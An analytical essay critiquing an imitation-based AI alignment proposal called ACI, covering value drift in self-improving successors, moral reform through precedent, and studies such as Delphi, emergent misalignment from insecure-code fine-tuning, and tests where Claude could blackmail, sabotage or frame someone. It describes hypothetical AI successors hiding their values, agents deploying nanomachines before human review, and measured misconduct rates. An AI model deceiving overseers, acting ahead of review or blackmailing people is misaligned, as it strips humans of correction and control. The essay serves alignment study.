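Pyinya's account of the more efficient factory raises the question of how an imitator can outdo the person it imitates. If the operator makes 1,000 paperclips a day, the most likely continuation of her record is another 1,000 tomorrow. More computing power helps a practical agent predict this more accurately and so copy the operator more faithfully, but that alone doesn't make it more productive.

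An agent that imitates its operator can do more than she does by acting faster or running in many copies. Each action may still be what she would have done, but the combined effect can be different. She might buy a hundredth of the wire on the local market without affecting anyone. An agent that placed 50 times as many orders, each as polite and lawful as hers, would take half the supply and might put other buyers out of business.

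Imitators can also outperform the individuals they copy by leaving out their mistakes. Edwin Zhang and colleagues reported in *Transcendence* (2024) that a neural network trained on chess games by players rated up to 1000 could play at about 1500 when it strongly favoured the moves it rated most likely. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the good move is often the most common one. Moral mistakes can cancel out too, if one clerk is careless with change and another with receipts. As with the cashier's foreign coins, this doesn't help with mistakes that nearly everyone makes.

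Finding new ways to carry out old policies is the more ambitious route. The agent needs a policy that describes what the operator was trying to do and treats her limited ability as changeable. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a person's aims from her abilities. Suppose the operator turns off the press at six every evening. If she does it because she is tired, an agent that never tires can serve her purpose by running the press all night, but if she does it so that the neighbours can sleep, running it all night would be wrong. An agent that copies only her actions stops at six in either case.

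This is awkward for Pyinya, because an agent that copies literally can use few new methods, and using new methods brings back the risk of misunderstanding the operator's purposes.

### Agents that improve themselves

An agent may also become more able by designing its own successors. Researchers call a system that starts this process a seed AI. A common argument is that it would take care to keep its utility function, since a successor with different aims would serve its present aims badly. Pyinya thinks it would fail, because no protection is perfect and small changes could go unnoticed and accumulate like mutations. A cleverer successor could also hide its values from its designer. Pyinya adds that mammals didn't keep the values of fish, and that bright children revise what their parents taught them.

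The example of fish is weak evidence, because fish never tried to preserve their values. Deception can't explain how a successor's values began to change, because the successor has a reason to deceive its designer only if its values have already changed. The accumulation of small risks over many redesigns is a more serious problem. If each redesign has a 1 per cent chance of altering a norm, the norm has only an even chance of surviving 69 redesigns.

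But this counts against ACI too, because if nobody can reliably pass values on to a cleverer successor, an ACI agent can't reliably pass on respect for people. Pyinya finds it hard to imagine a superhuman AI content with the values it started with, and says that an ACI agent may stop pursuing its earlier goal as its competence grows. Pyinya needs to explain why the agent would stop making paperclips but still respect people, since it learned both from the same recordings.

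With ACI, people can store the original recordings outside the agent, so each successor can learn from them instead of from its predecessor's behaviour. Mistakes then don't accumulate from one generation to the next, as long as the copies are accurate.

The agent may still reinterpret the recordings. Pyinya accepts that a practical agent will revise its estimate of its utilities when its computing improves. This could be an improvement. A stronger agent might notice that the operator always chose suppliers with good safety records, where a weaker one noticed only that she bought cheaply. However, the policy "cooperate with people while you need their help" requires forecasting whether help is still needed, and a weak agent may lack the computing time to run that policy. More computing power could bring the policy into the mixture at about the time the agent stops needing help.

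### Cases without precedent

Pyinya's example of an unprecedented case is an agent that develops nanotechnology to make paperclips faster. These tiny machines could change society and even the form of human life, and Pyinya thinks there may be no settled answer to how strictly people should regulate them. In another supervised stage, people choose among the technologies the agent offers, and so choose their future way of life. Some choices are better than others, but in Pyinya's view none is best, just as there is no best species.

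Leaving such a decision to people is sensible, but nothing in ACI makes the agent wait for them to decide. Solomonoff induction gives probabilities for any situation, so the agent always has an action to take. Suppose that no law mentions nanomachines, and that the operator introduced every earlier improvement as soon as it was ready. The agent would then most likely build the machines, and its reviewers would learn about them afterwards. The cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda would stop and ask only if its leading policies disagreed about the machines, so it would go ahead without asking if they all favoured building them.

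The agent also influences the review. If it draws up three proposals that all include nanomachines, people can't reject the machines by choosing one of the three. They could refuse all three, but only if they realised there were other possibilities.

Pyinya predicts that people and the agent will influence each other, and calls this human–AI coevolution. People come to value the machines they depend on, as a taxi driver values her taxi, and the agent learns from the preferences that people then have. But this makes people's approval weaker evidence that the machines are good for them. If people still approve of nanomachines after 20 years, the agent would learn the same lesson whether the machines had been good for them or people had just grown used to them.

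To keep the process safe, Pyinya wants AI to improve no faster than people can adapt. Suppose people need five years to see what a new technology does to their lives, and the agent introduces one a month. At any time, people are using 60 technologies that nobody has properly judged. ACI has no rule to slow the agent down, so the people who run the factory would have to do it, even if their competitors did not.

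Pyinya also argues that machines will always need people because of their experience. A superintelligence with trillions of sensors would have collected information only since its creation, whereas humans carry the results of billions of years of evolution in their genes and culture. Pyinya compares this experience to the electricity that a supercomputer draws from ordinary industry. But a supercomputer needs a continuous supply of electricity, while a machine needs to copy a record of human experience only once. After that, the agent would need living people only to learn how they judge new situations, and only if its policies led it to care about their judgements.

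Pyinya does not promise that people and AI will coexist successfully. Coevolution will take values further and further from today's, and no value can last without constant selection pressure. If that is right, respect for people will last only while something removes the agents that lack it. People can switch such agents off today, but if they lost that ability, respect might disappear from one generation of machines to the next, even if no agent had ever learned to cooperate only while it needed help.

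### What judges can do with a precedent

Common-law courts, to which Pyinya compares ACI, have long experience with new cases. In 1852, New York's highest court held a dealer responsible for a jar of poison mislabelled as dandelion extract. A woman who took the poison could claim against him although she had bought it from somebody else. In 1870, the court declined to apply this ruling to a saw's broken balance wheel. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), it considered a car whose wooden wheel had collapsed.

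Judge Benjamin Cardozo extended the poison ruling to anything reasonably certain to endanger life if made carelessly. He distinguished the saw case, leaving the old decision standing because he found relevant differences, including that the buyer had known the saw's balance wheel was defective.

ACI can do something similar. The rule "the maker is liable for things that are dangerous if badly made, unless the buyer knew of the fault" fits the two earlier cases and covers the car. The rule "sellers are liable for poisons" also fits the earlier cases, but it would leave the driver without compensation. Solomonoff induction would give more weight to the shorter rule, while Cardozo had to give reasons that other judges could examine and reject.

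Overruling is different, because the judge declares that an earlier decision was wrong. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the United States Supreme Court allowed racially separate railway carriages, and later decisions relied on that ruling. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court held that separate public schools are inherently unequal and rejected anything in *Plessy* that contradicted this.

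An ACI agent given only the decisions up to 1930 would probably have predicted further approval of segregation. Given also the decisions from 1938 to 1950, several of which favoured Black applicants to law and graduate schools, it might have predicted *Brown*. But it would still have kept *Plessy* in its record as an example of right behaviour.

In ACI, then, only the people who edit the record can overrule a precedent. Pyinya proposes partly automating this by giving older precedents less weight, at a rate that matches how quickly the world and the agent change. If an example's weight halves every ten years, 1,000 examples from 50 years ago count for about as much as 31 new ones. This would gradually free the agent from outdated customs. However, it would also reduce a 40-year-old example of a well-run fire evacuation to a sixteenth of its original weight, though fires are as dangerous as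 ever, and it would give full weight to a recent injustice.

### A wrong that was common practice

In the early 1740s, John Woolman worked in a shop in Mount Holly, New Jersey. His employer sold an enslaved woman and told him to write the bill of sale. Woolman wrote it, but said in front of the buyer and seller that he thought keeping slaves was inconsistent with Christianity. He later refused when another man asked him to write a similar document. Woolman spent much of his life persuading his fellow Quakers to give up slavery, and in 1776 their Philadelphia meeting decided to expel members who kept slaves.

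If an ACI agent learned a clerk's work from the shops of the 1740s, and its record contained 500 bills of sale for enslaved people and no refusals, it would write the next bill.

The clerks in the record also say that we should treat others as we would wish them to treat us. If an exception for enslaved people takes 30 bits to describe, the reformer's simpler version of the principle, without the exception, starts with 2^30 times the weight, or odds of about a billion to one. But if someone who followed that version would write a bill of sale only one time in 100, in a moment of weakness, each bill in the record divides these odds by 100. Five bills are enough to put the version with the exception ahead, and the other 495 make it practically certain.

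A defender of ACI can reply that a fuller record would also contain criticism and reform, such as Woolman's protest and the 1688 petition in which four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, used the same principle against slavery. From such material, the agent might learn that these protests tend to succeed in the end, and forecast that people would one day condemn slavery. But the forecast wouldn't change what it did in the shop, because the clerks in its record acted on the customs of their own time. Some trends also lead away from justice. Between 1662 and 1705, Virginia passed laws that made slavery hereditary and increasingly harsh, and an agent that extended this trend would have expected slavery to get worse.

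Induction could produce a real moral reform if the agent instead learned the reformers' way of reasoning. Reformers take a principle that people already accept, point to a group that people exclude from it, and ask what justifies the difference. A program can represent this procedure, so ACI's mixture includes policies that follow it. If the record showed people using the procedure on many other questions and then acting on their conclusions, the agent might apply it to slavery, even if the record contained no example of someone refusing to write a bill of sale.

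This depends on which entries count as right. If both the clerks who write the bills and the reformers who condemn them count as right, the agent has to find a rule that fits both. The simplest may be that clerks write bills and reformers make speeches. To get an agent that refuses to write the bills, somebody would have to remove them from the record, and that person would already have judged them wrong on the agent's behalf.

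### What trained predictors have learned

Pyinya expects practical agents to approximate ACI. Neural networks that learn from examples offer some evidence about how approximations might behave, but they aren't Solomonoff inductors. Training adjusts the internal settings of one network instead of weighing all programs, and what the network has already learned affects what it learns from new examples.

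In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. The judgements came mainly from educated, white American crowdworkers. On examples left out of its training data, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, a general-purpose model. When trained on a thousandth of the examples, Delphi still matched 86.9 per cent of the labels.

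The researchers also wrote 259 situations of varying complexity to test how added context changed Delphi's judgements. For instance, Delphi accepts killing a bear to save a child, but not to please a child. When new context made people judge an act more or less favourably, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5 per cent of cases the size of the change also matched. This is good evidence that a predictor can extend moral judgements to unfamiliar combinations of familiar things.

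Delphi does less well with unusual questions. Jiang and colleagues report that it makes mistakes people rarely make, on questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi also struggled to judge unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry, which is worrying for a robot that has to obey the law. In an example of unfamiliar scale from Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children and called it wasteful only when the sum was $15 billion. A very capable agent would regularly deal with quantities that its demonstrators never handled.

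One Delphi experiment is relevant to moral reform. The researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, such as "poor people", to make about 8,000 statements. Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3 per cent of them. The failures fell to 0.2 per cent when the statements said that people *should* have the right, rather than that they had it. So a predictor can learn from people's judgements that their ideals are better than their practice. Whether it acts on the ideals or the practice would still depend on the people who used it.

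Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to the whole approach of learning ethics from people's judgements. They think it is a category error to average moral judgements as if they were guesses at the weight of an ox. Averaging the guesses gives a good estimate because the ox has a weight to measure. The average moral judgement tends to reflect the majority or the status quo, and majorities once accepted slavery and the persecution of gay people. In their view, norms improve through debate and dissent, and a model that only issues judgements gives people no way to contest them.

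The criticism applies to an ACI agent whose reviewers vote on its examples. It is weaker against a record that includes the debate itself, though the agent would still be predicting the argument without being accountable to anyone. Jiang and colleagues accept that learning from examples alone passes on shared prejudices. They follow the philosopher John Rawls, who held that general principles and judgements about cases should correct each other. One of their hybrid systems combines Delphi's predictions with explicit rules, such as a rule against killing, and looks for the judgement that best satisfies them all. The rules let the system reject some of what it learned from examples, which ACI cannot do.

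In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. A model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class did not show this broader change.

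The code was insecure in both versions, so the model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would write it in each situation. For ACI, a few dishonest entries about paperclip sales might therefore affect how the agent treats people in general. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that questions were less likely to produce misaligned answers the further they lay from the harmful training examples, as measured in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. Good conduct may also spread unevenly, though the experiment did not test that.

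Kutasov and Jermyn's team at the AI company Anthropic made a direct comparison between training on good actions and training on good actions with reasons. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained versions of the model on different sets of examples. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

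| Training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| The assistant resists a similar temptation | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The assistant resists and explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

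The examples of good actions helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the tests and all showed the right choice. The advice examples worked far better for the amount of data, although in them the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Extensive practice on near-copies of the test improved results on that test without a comparable improvement elsewhere, so judging an ACI agent only on familiar cases could be misleading.

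The experiment doesn't show that the reasons alone made the difference. In a final revision, a Claude model rewrote each answer in the advice examples to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without this revision, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too. The explanations were written for the user, so they may not reflect what produced the model's choices. The team was also testing its own company's model.

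Even so, the results give ACI's designers a practical reason to have the operator explain her decisions, including why she turns the press off at six.
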